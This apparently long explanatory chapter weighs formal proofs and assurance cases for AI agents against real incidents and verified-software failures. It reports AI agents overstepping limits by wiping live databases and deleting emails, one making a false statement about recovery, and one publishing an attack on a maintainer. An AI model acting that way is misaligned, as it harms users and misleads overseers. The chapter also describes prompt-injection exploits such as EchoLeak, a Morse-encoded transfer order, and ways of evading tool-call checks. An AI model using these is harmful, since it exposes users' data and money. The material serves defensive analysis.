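In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. The exploit, known as EchoLeak, required the victim to use Copilot but not to click on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues class it as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer.

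Flow control addresses this kind of case. The email is untrusted, the data is confidential, and the attacker is not one of its permitted readers, so the condition $S \sqsubseteq R$ fails. Sending the data also fails Dongol's test, because an agent that ignored instructions in emails would never send it to the attacker.

The theorem still has to cover the channel that leaks the data. The Copilot exploit worked partly because Copilot displayed content automatically. In four of the injection exploits that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, the product showed an image in the agent's reply, and fetching the image sent the data to the attacker. FIDES doesn't check replies to the user, so a developer who models a reply as text that only the user sees could prove a secrecy theorem and still have this leak. The developer would need to treat each image request as an outgoing message.

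| Incident | Guarantee that could have applied | What somebody had to write first | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | every action obeys a policy | no access to live data from development | the false statement about recovery |
| DataTalks.Club | every action obeys a policy, checked at the cloud interface | delete only what this task created | needless duplicates; a deletion that bypasses the monitor |
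| OpenClaw | control-flow integrity, or a policy on approvals | a plan made before reading, or a typed approval for each email | poor suggestions that the user approves |
| PocketOS | containment of the token's permissions | an outer limit of domain changes only | deletion of a staging volume |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | secrecy of information flow | readers for each document, and a rule for image requests | false or slanted text in the reply |

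### What the replications support

These judgments are about what would have happened, and nobody can rerun Lemkin's session to check them. Wang, Alam and colleagues came closest by rebuilding incidents. At least one model repeated the reported harm in 89% of the 108 replications, although in 23 of them only an older or weaker model did.

The Replit replication supports separating the databases. The models wiped live records in about half of the sessions with a shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary one. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions. In the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code, the two models tested asked for permission because of the freeze.

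The evidence on the other deletions is weaker. GPT-5.6-luna deleted no emails in 30 repeats of the inbox case. No session in the two commercial products repeated the Terraform deletion, and no model repeated it in a separate version built on simulated cloud tools. This doesn't show that the original reports were wrong, because they seldom include the earlier conversation that led the agent to the harmful step, and anyone replicating the incident has to guess it.

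No model reproduced EchoLeak, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the injected request as an attack and refused it. Across twelve exploits of this kind, the five main models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Flow control may therefore add little protection for current models against these published attacks. But five of the eight exploits later tested on the older GPT-4.1-mini still worked, and attackers can write new ones.

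The replications also tested defences from the incident reports and vendors' fixes. None came with a proof, but many enforced rules like those in the table. With checks on tool calls, such as approved lists and spending caps, the models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions. When the testers changed the form of the harmful action, the models caused harm in 98 of 352. For example, one check searched outgoing messages for account balances but missed them in an attachment. Tracking where data came from did better, with no harm in 141 sessions, and harm in 3 of 62 after such changes. The testers ran the defences on different sets of incidents, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result for tool-call checks fits the Terraform case, where a rule about the command's text would have missed its effect.

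### The nine cases in the insurance paper

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* addresses a similar question for nine incidents. In its scheme, an agent's provider deposits money that a user receives if the record of tool calls shows that a promise was broken. Each promise is a formula, much like a monitor's rule, but a program evaluates it only after the harm has happened.

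In the paper's analysis, a promise could apply in eight of the nine cases, always with conditions. These include Replit and OpenClaw, both classed as destructive actions without consent. For the promise to apply to Replit, the provider would have had to declare the database tool destructive in advance. In the replication, however, the agent destroyed the records by running the project's ordinary tests, and few providers would list a test command as destructive. For OpenClaw, according to the paper, the promise could flag only an unapproved command, not the lost emails, if the agent deleted them through a shell. Yue's screenshot suggests that the agent did use a shell.

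Provable guarantees suit payments much better. In one case, an attacker hid a transfer order in Morse code. The chatbot Grok decoded it and passed it to a bot with access to a wallet, and the bot sent away tokens worth about 150,000 dollars. In another, a stranger asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for about 320 dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, and the agent mistakenly sent its entire holding, worth about 450,000 dollars by its operator's estimate. A spending cap and a list of approved recipients, like Paul's, could have stopped both payments, although only one involved an attack. The amount and the recipient are arguments of the call, so a rule can check them without predicting what the call will do.

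The ninth case does not fit any of the promises. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking him. A monitor could record the call that published the article and require approval first, but no formula in the scheme can determine whether the article was defamatory.

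## Where formally verified software has failed

None of the agents in those incidents had a proved guarantee, so the incidents can't show how well guarantees hold up in use. Older verified software provides better evidence because some of it has had machine-checked proofs for well over a decade, and other researchers have worked hard to find faults in it.

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs long before that. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs need. In *Program Verification* (1988), James Fetzer objected on logical grounds that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, but only experience can show what a running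 program will do, because it is a physical process. Dickson's critique of proofs about the physical world starts from much the same point. Defenders of verification answered the 1979 paper by pointing out that a computer can check the tedious steps. In response to Fetzer, they pointed out that all applied mathematics reasons about models of physical things, and engineers still rely on it. Both answers are reasonable, but they don't establish how often the model and the machine differ in ways that matter.

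### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the software that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, as Tolmach and Klaus explain. According to seL4's documentation, the proof also rules out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks. On some processors, an automatic tool also verifies the compiled binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

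The developers of seL4 publish the assumptions behind its proofs. These cover the assembly code, the start-up code and direct memory access, which lets many devices, such as network cards, write incoming data into memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so the proofs assume either that there are no such devices or that they work correctly. Anyone who installs one has to verify its driver for the guarantee to hold.

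Another item concerns virtual memory, which separates programs from each other but can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved a set of conditions under which this causes no trouble, but they did not machine-check that the set was complete, and they say readers have to trust them on this point.

seL4's confidentiality theorem assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the developers publicly acknowledge, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The secrecy proofs for FIDES and LLMbda also leave out timing.

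### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. The proof assumes that its formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are correct. When outsiders tested CompCert, the proof did not cover some parts of the compiler.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested the formally verified compiler CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has one correct output, a single number. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the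 two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception. One of its errors involved this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0. This bug and five like it were in front-end code that had no proof.

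Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction that contained the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for it, which allow values from −32,768 to 32,767. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

However, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster. They had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs there, and it had found them in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover those, but it is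 strong evidence that the proof removed a kind of bug that good engineers otherwise leave behind. Partly because of the team's bug reports, CompCert's main developer also extended the proofs to the type conversions that had caused errors.

### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all keep copies of data on several servers. The developers of IronFleet and Verdi set out to prove that clients get the same answers as if one server had handled every request in turn. Chapar's weaker property is that a client that sees an effect must also be able to see its cause.

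The proofs rely on assumptions about how the network, disk and memory behave. A few hundred lines of unverified code, called the shim layer, connect the verified program to the real network, disk and memory. The study found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | a check in a client program that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | the tool could accept an incorrect program if it received a signal from the operating system |
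| Shim layer, communication | 5 | a server applied the same update twice when the network duplicated a packet |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | a server erased its old snapshot before it had saved the new one |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | a message to a server that had fallen behind was too large for the buffer |

One of the communication bugs closely resembles prompt injection. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not escape line breaks inside the data. A client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would run both. Later requests then got the wrong answers.

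IronFleet's specification omitted a feature that users depend on, so the proof did not cover it. When a client resends a request because it got no reply, the server should recognize the duplicate and act only once. IronFleet did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the program still passed verification. With the feature off, a verified server asked to "pay the printer €430" could have paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. Paul's approval rule also lacks it.

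In another case, the code that crashed was itself generated from a proved program. To list the log entries that a lagging server had missed, a function in Verdi called itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory set aside for them. The proof showed that the function returns the right list, but the model had no memory limit.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the complicated rules servers follow to reach agreement. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no shim-layer bugs.

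Jones (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods. The study can't show which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, because it covered three research prototypes and nobody gave a rival team the same budget for testing. It supports the narrower conclusion that the proved parts had very few faults.

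The study also suggests that testing helps most at the shim layer. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests this layer with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and false error messages. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so it may do worse on new ones.

### WPA2 and the second installation of a key

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network secured with the WPA2 protocol, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and three colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a 2017 paper by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, described an attack on it that works even when the devices follow the standard.

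The laptop installs the key after the third message and then sends the fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the laptop reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter that numbers its packets. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the laptop encrypts each packet $p$ by combining it with a string of bits $F(k,n)$, computed from the key $k$ and the counter $n$:

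$$c = p \oplus F(k,n).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two packets use the same key and counter, $F(k,n)$ cancels out:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

Suppose the attacker records $c_1 = 1001$ and $c_2 = 0101$, which gives $p_1 \oplus p_2 = 1100$. If the attacker can guess that the first packet was 1010, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can work out that the second was 0110.

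The attack never reveals $k$, so the theorem from 2005 remains true. But the model behind it did not specify when a device installs the key, so the proof could not rule out installing it twice. The encryption also requires that no two packets use the same pair $(k,n)$, an ordinary safety property that a monitor could check. Developers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

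### How the faults were distributed

The two bug-finding studies found 24 faults that can be sorted by location. The table omits a few CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues did not report where those faults were.

| Study | Proved logic | Specification or formal model | Unproved code and its environment | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

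The last 11 include the crash in Verdi's generated code, which was correct except that it needed too much memory. The WPA2 flaw would count as a specification error.

The zeros are informative because both groups searched hard for faults in the proved parts. The other columns are less reliable as proportions, because Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and excluded the operating system and the hardware. Even so, most of the faults were in small pieces of code that connect the proved parts to what lies outside them. In an agent, the corresponding pieces are the code that turns a model's request into a typed action, labels incoming data and calls the bank.

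### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but that changed quickly in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The statements came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project bombards libraries with random inputs, through small test programs that each pass the input to some of a library's functions. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes, the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems. For a test program $T$, the theorem is

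$$\forall x:\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; T(x) \text{ exits normally},$$

which means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of testing could establish this. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. They run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a typical program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

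The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for them, so some of the theorems are about the corrected code and don't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

The theorems model a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on Linux and a RISC-V processor. The model leaves out libraries that load while a program runs, and faulty hardware. An application may also call a library's functions in an order that no test program uses. The proofs also don't apply to the same library compiled for x86, the processor family in most servers, because that binary contains different instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof about a complete Linux program on x86.

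The biggest limit is that the theorem rules out only crashes, and a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If a library read the printer's invoice for €430 as €4,300 and exited normally, the no-crash theorem would still hold.

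Claude proved more in a few cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To test that description, the researchers ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the other roughly 850 programs involved known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it covers only the formal description, and Python is defined largely by what the standard interpreter does.

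### The debate over what these proofs establish

Optimists argue that proofs suit language models because errors in them do no harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model can invent nonsense and the checker will simply reject it, and would rather have a proof than a human review of AI-written code. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, adds that proofs could speed up programming. In one case, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. With a compression library, by contrast, an agent can change the code freely as long as it can still prove that

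$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This works because the requirement is short and everyone agrees on it. For the database, somebody would have had to think of writing an equally clear requirement about storage. Lorica's example is lean-zip, the library where an AI agent found bugs only outside the proved code.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that machine-written formal models are good at finding bugs. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But they say finding bugs doesn't show that the code is correct, because an AI-written formal model may not match the program, as in the Etcd case. They recommend a fixed translator, because correcting a mistake in one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. Specifications are another problem. One agent they cite got 89.5% of graduate-level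 mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property that was proved. When proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and readers could assume that the theorem was worth proving. They can't assume that when an agent can produce a proof in an afternoon. Keles also argues that a test is easier for a person to judge than a proof. Anyone can check a bug report by trying its one failing input, but a proof covers all inputs, and a single wrong definition can undermine it.

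In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of SP1, a cryptographic system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. Gunton later reviewed the work and concluded that it had established strong security properties for certain parts of SP1, but also described gaps that nobody had known about at the time.

Some requirements may never be expressible as theorems. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominently". The post proposes that an agent record its reasons and the files it relied on. A program can then check that the record exists and is up to date, and other agents can review the reasoning later. This is much weaker than a proof, but it can be used for requirements that can't be proved.

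The size of the new proofs also brings back De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection from 1979. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs about the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The proofs connect the security of the protocol to the unmodified machine code, which the WPA2 proof did not do. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines, because Lean checks them. The 1979 objection now applies to the 26,000 lines, which people still have to read, discuss and use before they have good reason to trust them.

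## Assurance cases and the place of a proof in them

Even with a trustworthy proof, Paul can't decide whether to let the assistant pay the firm's bills until he knows if the theorem describes the system in his office, how often the assistant misreads a request, and what the firm would do about a wrong payment. Engineers in older industries combine such answers in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a given use. When the argument concerns safety, they usually call it a safety case. Under the definition from the security company NCC Group (2024), the argument may also conclude that the system is not dependable enough.

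In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) trace the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had observed that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Offshore oil, railways, defence and car manufacturing now use safety cases, as do some makers of medical devices.

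### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant pays only approved suppliers". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report, a log or a proof file. An argument explains why some evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports a broader claim. The author starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims until each of the narrowest rests directly on evidence.

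Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw them. A common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s and set out in detail in Tim Kelly's 1998 thesis. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold assumptions and context, such as what "acceptably safe" means, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. *Combining Software Evidence*, a paper by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, including Kelly, explains that the structure helps developers decide which evidence they need and reviewers judge whether it is complete.

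A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a bank statement that lists a payment to an unapproved account. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the link between a claim and its support. For example, if every test invoice came from one supplier, good results would be weak evidence about invoices from other suppliers.

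### A case for the firm's assistant

Suppose Paul wants to support the claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for paying the firm's bills. He defines "acceptably safe" as expected losses below €1,000 a year and no single incident costing more than €5,000.

The assistant runs on software with a noninterference proof like the one for LLMbda. Ines names the supplier and the amount in each request, the account number comes from Paul's list, and the payment tool accepts only trusted values. A monitor with its own proof limits payments to €500 a day. Paul divides the top claim into five subclaims.

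| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Text from outsiders cannot cause or change a payment | the flow theorem |
| The assistant carries out Ines's requests correctly | tests on past requests |
| Ines has accurate information when she makes a request | a procedure: the program shows her the original invoice, and she reads it |
| Paul's rules are the ones the firm needs | review by Paul and Lena, planted errors, reports of incidents elsewhere |
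| The firm notices wrong payments before losses grow | the theorem about the daily limit, and Lena's check of the bank statement every Friday |

The flow theorem supports only the first claim. It covers the fraudster's invoice with the new bank details, but not a payment that goes to the wrong supplier because the model confused two similar names.

Paul needs tests for that. If the assistant handles 300 past requests without a wrong payment, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. The firm pays 480 bills a year, so the tests can't rule out nearly five wrong payments a year. At €200 each, those would cost about €950 if the firm recovered nothing, almost the whole allowance.

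Paul can't get a failure rate from incident records, but he can use them to find cases to test and rules he may have left out. After reading about PocketOS, he might look for forgotten access tokens.

The last claim depends on both the proof and Lena's Friday check. The monitor limits losses to €500 a day, and Lena looks at the statement every seven days, so an unnoticed fault can cost at most €3,500.

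A reviewer could object that none of the five claims covers a bill that the assistant never pays. This objection undercuts Paul's strategy. It is realistic because the noninterference theorem allows untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes, so a hostile email might stop a payment and leave the firm with a late fee. Paul has to add a sixth claim, that somebody notices unpaid bills in time, and support it with a weekly list of invoices due.

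### Turning assumptions into claims

The flow theorem holds only under certain assumptions, so Paul can't support the first claim with the proof file alone. He also has to state each assumption as a claim with its own evidence.

| Assumption of the theorem | Claim in the case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the checked tool | The bank accepts payment orders only from that tool | a test of every credential on the firm's computers, repeated after each installation |
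| Data sources have the right labels | All outside text is marked untrusted, and only Paul can edit the account list | marked test emails and an inspection of access rights |
| The formal model matches the program | The installed interpreter behaves like the one in the proof | random programs run on both, with the results compared |
| The trusted base works | The runtime, operating system and bank connection do their jobs | update records and tests with duplicated or interrupted messages |
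| The user's own words are trustworthy | Ines does not paste outsiders' text into her requests | staff training, and a warning when she pastes text |

An assurance case makes a known mistake if it cites evidence from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the system. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues call this "oversimplification" in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006).

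The structure also helps show which claims a change affects. If a developer installs the accounting plug-in that can pay the bank directly, the claim about payment orders becomes false. The claim about outsiders' text then loses its support, and so does the €3,500 limit, because the monitor doesn't see payments made through the plug-in. The two proofs share an assumption, so one change can undermine both.

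### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a stricter version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Conventional cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. An argument step in a conventional case often only has to be persuasive, whereas in Assurance 2.0 the narrower claims should logically entail the broader one. Authors may use inductive steps only "if absolutely necessary".

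Paul's three hundred correct test payments don't entail that the assistant's error rate is low. To make the step deductive, he has to add the premises that the test requests are a fair sample of future ones and that nobody changes the model or the tools afterwards. He also has to weaken the conclusion to "with 95% confidence, the error rate is below 1%". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call premises like Paul's sideclaims, which record the conditions under which a step is sound. They keep sideclaims apart from ordinary subclaims because sideclaims are often the main source of doubt. Stating the premises doesn't reduce the doubt about Paul's tests, but it lets a reviewer see the doubt and ask for evidence. The assumptions of a theorem fit naturally into sideclaims.

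Evidence enters the case in two steps. A measured claim states what the evidence is, such as "Lean accepted this file". A useful claim states what it means for the case, such as "in the model, outsiders' text cannot influence a payment". To judge whether evidence $E$ discriminates between a claim $C$ and its opposite, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

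$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose the assistant's true error rate is either 0.1% or 2%. It would pass all 300 tests with probability 74% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 300. The flow proof would pass Lean's check at either rate. Its ratio for the claim that the assistant carries out requests correctly is therefore 1, and the logarithm is zero, however long or well checked the proof is.

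Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters, and only then consider numbers. They must either refute each defeater or show that its risk is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt. They consider the number of residual doubts as well as the likelihood and severity of each, since hundreds of minor warnings from a code checker may matter when ten would not. Paul can't accept the risk that Lena will miss an occasional Friday as a residual doubt, because one missed check raises the maximum loss to €7,000, which exceeds his €5,000 limit. He therefore needs a substitute for Lena.

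The intended standard is indefeasibility, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. This is hard to meet for an agent whose model the supplier may replace next month. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of residual doubt, which concern the logic, the evidence, and steps that are valid but unsound in the context of use. It proposes a fourth, "contextual doubt", about outside events the developer can't control. One way to manage such doubts is to keep checking the case while the system is in use.

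### The dispute over numbers

Paul may want to know how confident the whole case should make him. Let $\mathrm{conf}(X)$ be the probability that an assessor gives to claim $X$. If a conclusion needs $n$ claims to be true, then however they depend on each other,

$$\mathrm{conf}(\text{conclusion}) \ge \max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \mathrm{conf}(X_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Suppose Paul is certain of the flow proof and 97% confident in each of its five assumptions. The doubts add up to 15%, so he can be at least 85% confident that outsiders' text can't affect payments. To raise this figure, he needs better evidence about the assumptions.

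Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this calculation for whole cases but now restrict it to special circumstances. The result keeps falling as the argument grows, even when the extra claims should be reassuring. For instance, using both testing and code analysis to look for the same fault should raise confidence. Their new method uses a different formula for each kind of relationship between claims. For a theorem's assumptions, which must all hold, the sum of doubts still gives a valid lower limit on confidence.

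Graydon and Holloway doubt that any such calculation is ready for decisions about safety. They reviewed twelve proposed techniques and tried to make each produce an implausible answer, usually by changing an input in the proposer's own example. They succeeded with nine, and the other three had no worked example they could adapt.

In one technique, confidence that a system is safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Techniques based on averages were skewed by how claims were divided. Two claims with confidence 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

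Averaging is especially unsuitable for proofs, because a proof should not make up for a wrong specification. In one published example, confidence that a computation was correct was the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, 10% confidence in the specification and full confidence in the proof would give 55% confidence that the computation was correct.

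Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples don't threaten their approach, because reviewers would reject a case whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in a sideclaim. In the hazard example, the method gives a confidence of 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%. They call the ten-part example contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign should inspire less confidence than the whole.

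This answers the particular counterexamples, but it makes the result depend on reviewers spotting every unsound step. It also doesn't supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as a controlled experiment or a historical study showing that the numbers predict anything. The best empirical support for any of the twelve techniques was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Eight of those experts neither agreed nor disagreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

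The numbers can still help people compare options. Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group give their purpose as to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". One formula from Bloomfield and Rushby's report shows why this is worth doing. Let $p$ be the confidence that the case is right, $R_1$ the risk if it is right and $R_0$ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

$$R = p\,R_1 + (1-p)\,R_0.$$

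If Paul expects to lose €200 a year when the case is right and €20,000 when it is wrong, and is 95% confident in it, his expected loss is €190 + €1,000 = €1,190. Most of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong. Halving the assistant's ordinary errors would save about €95, while raising $p$ to 98% would save almost €600. All of these inputs are guesses, but raising $p$ would still save more even if they changed quite a lot.

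### Whether cases improve safety

Published cases contain many weak arguments. Greenwell and colleagues chose three of eight publicly available cases, and two reviewers checked each for fallacies. They found 29 in a European plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically, 2 in a Swiss proposal for storing radioactive waste, and 14 in a study of air traffic control across Europe. In the first case, four premises supported a claim that the training for flight crews was valid, but three of them stated only that parts of the training had been specified. The argument in the air traffic control study relied on the safety of each region and did not consider what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next.

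Both air traffic cases were preliminary, and a bad argument doesn't mean the system is unsafe. Only 4 of the 29 fallacies in the first case were marked by both reviewers, partly because one stopped marking an inference that appeared repeatedly. A single reviewer could therefore miss much of what another would find.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

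The Haddon-Cave review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The review also concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It can therefore be cited both against safety cases as people actually write them and in favour of doing them properly. An office where an AI assistant has paid bills for a year without trouble could easily assume that the assistant is safe for the same reason.

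Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method, and her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is one of the main critiques of it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes one of her objections as confirmation bias, meaning that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A regulator who reads their argument may adopt their point of view. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

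Defenders of safety cases have asked why confirmation bias should be peculiar to them. In a mailing-list exchange about Leveson's view, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft parts under a different system don't also suffer badly from it. Another message in the exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached them. This is one person's experience, and comparing the two systems would not reveal a bias that affects both.

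Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so the evidence doesn't show that safety cases reduce accidents or that another method does better. Searching for defeaters is a sensible precaution against confirmation bias, provided that the people searching don't depend on a favourable answer.

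Automation could make the paperwork problem worse. Language models can already generate assurance cases, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewing them is still mostly manual. The paper turns review criteria into formal rules and has a model apply them, but still recommends human involvement. If cases come to take much less work to write than to review, firms could end up with more documents like the Nimrod's.

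### Safety cases for AI

In 2024, researchers began adapting the method to advanced AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for why an AI system would not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would stop it, it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with outside researchers on a template for the first kind. The template starts from ways a model could help with a cyberattack and derives test tasks from them. The model's failure at those tasks is then used as evidence that it is unable to give such help.

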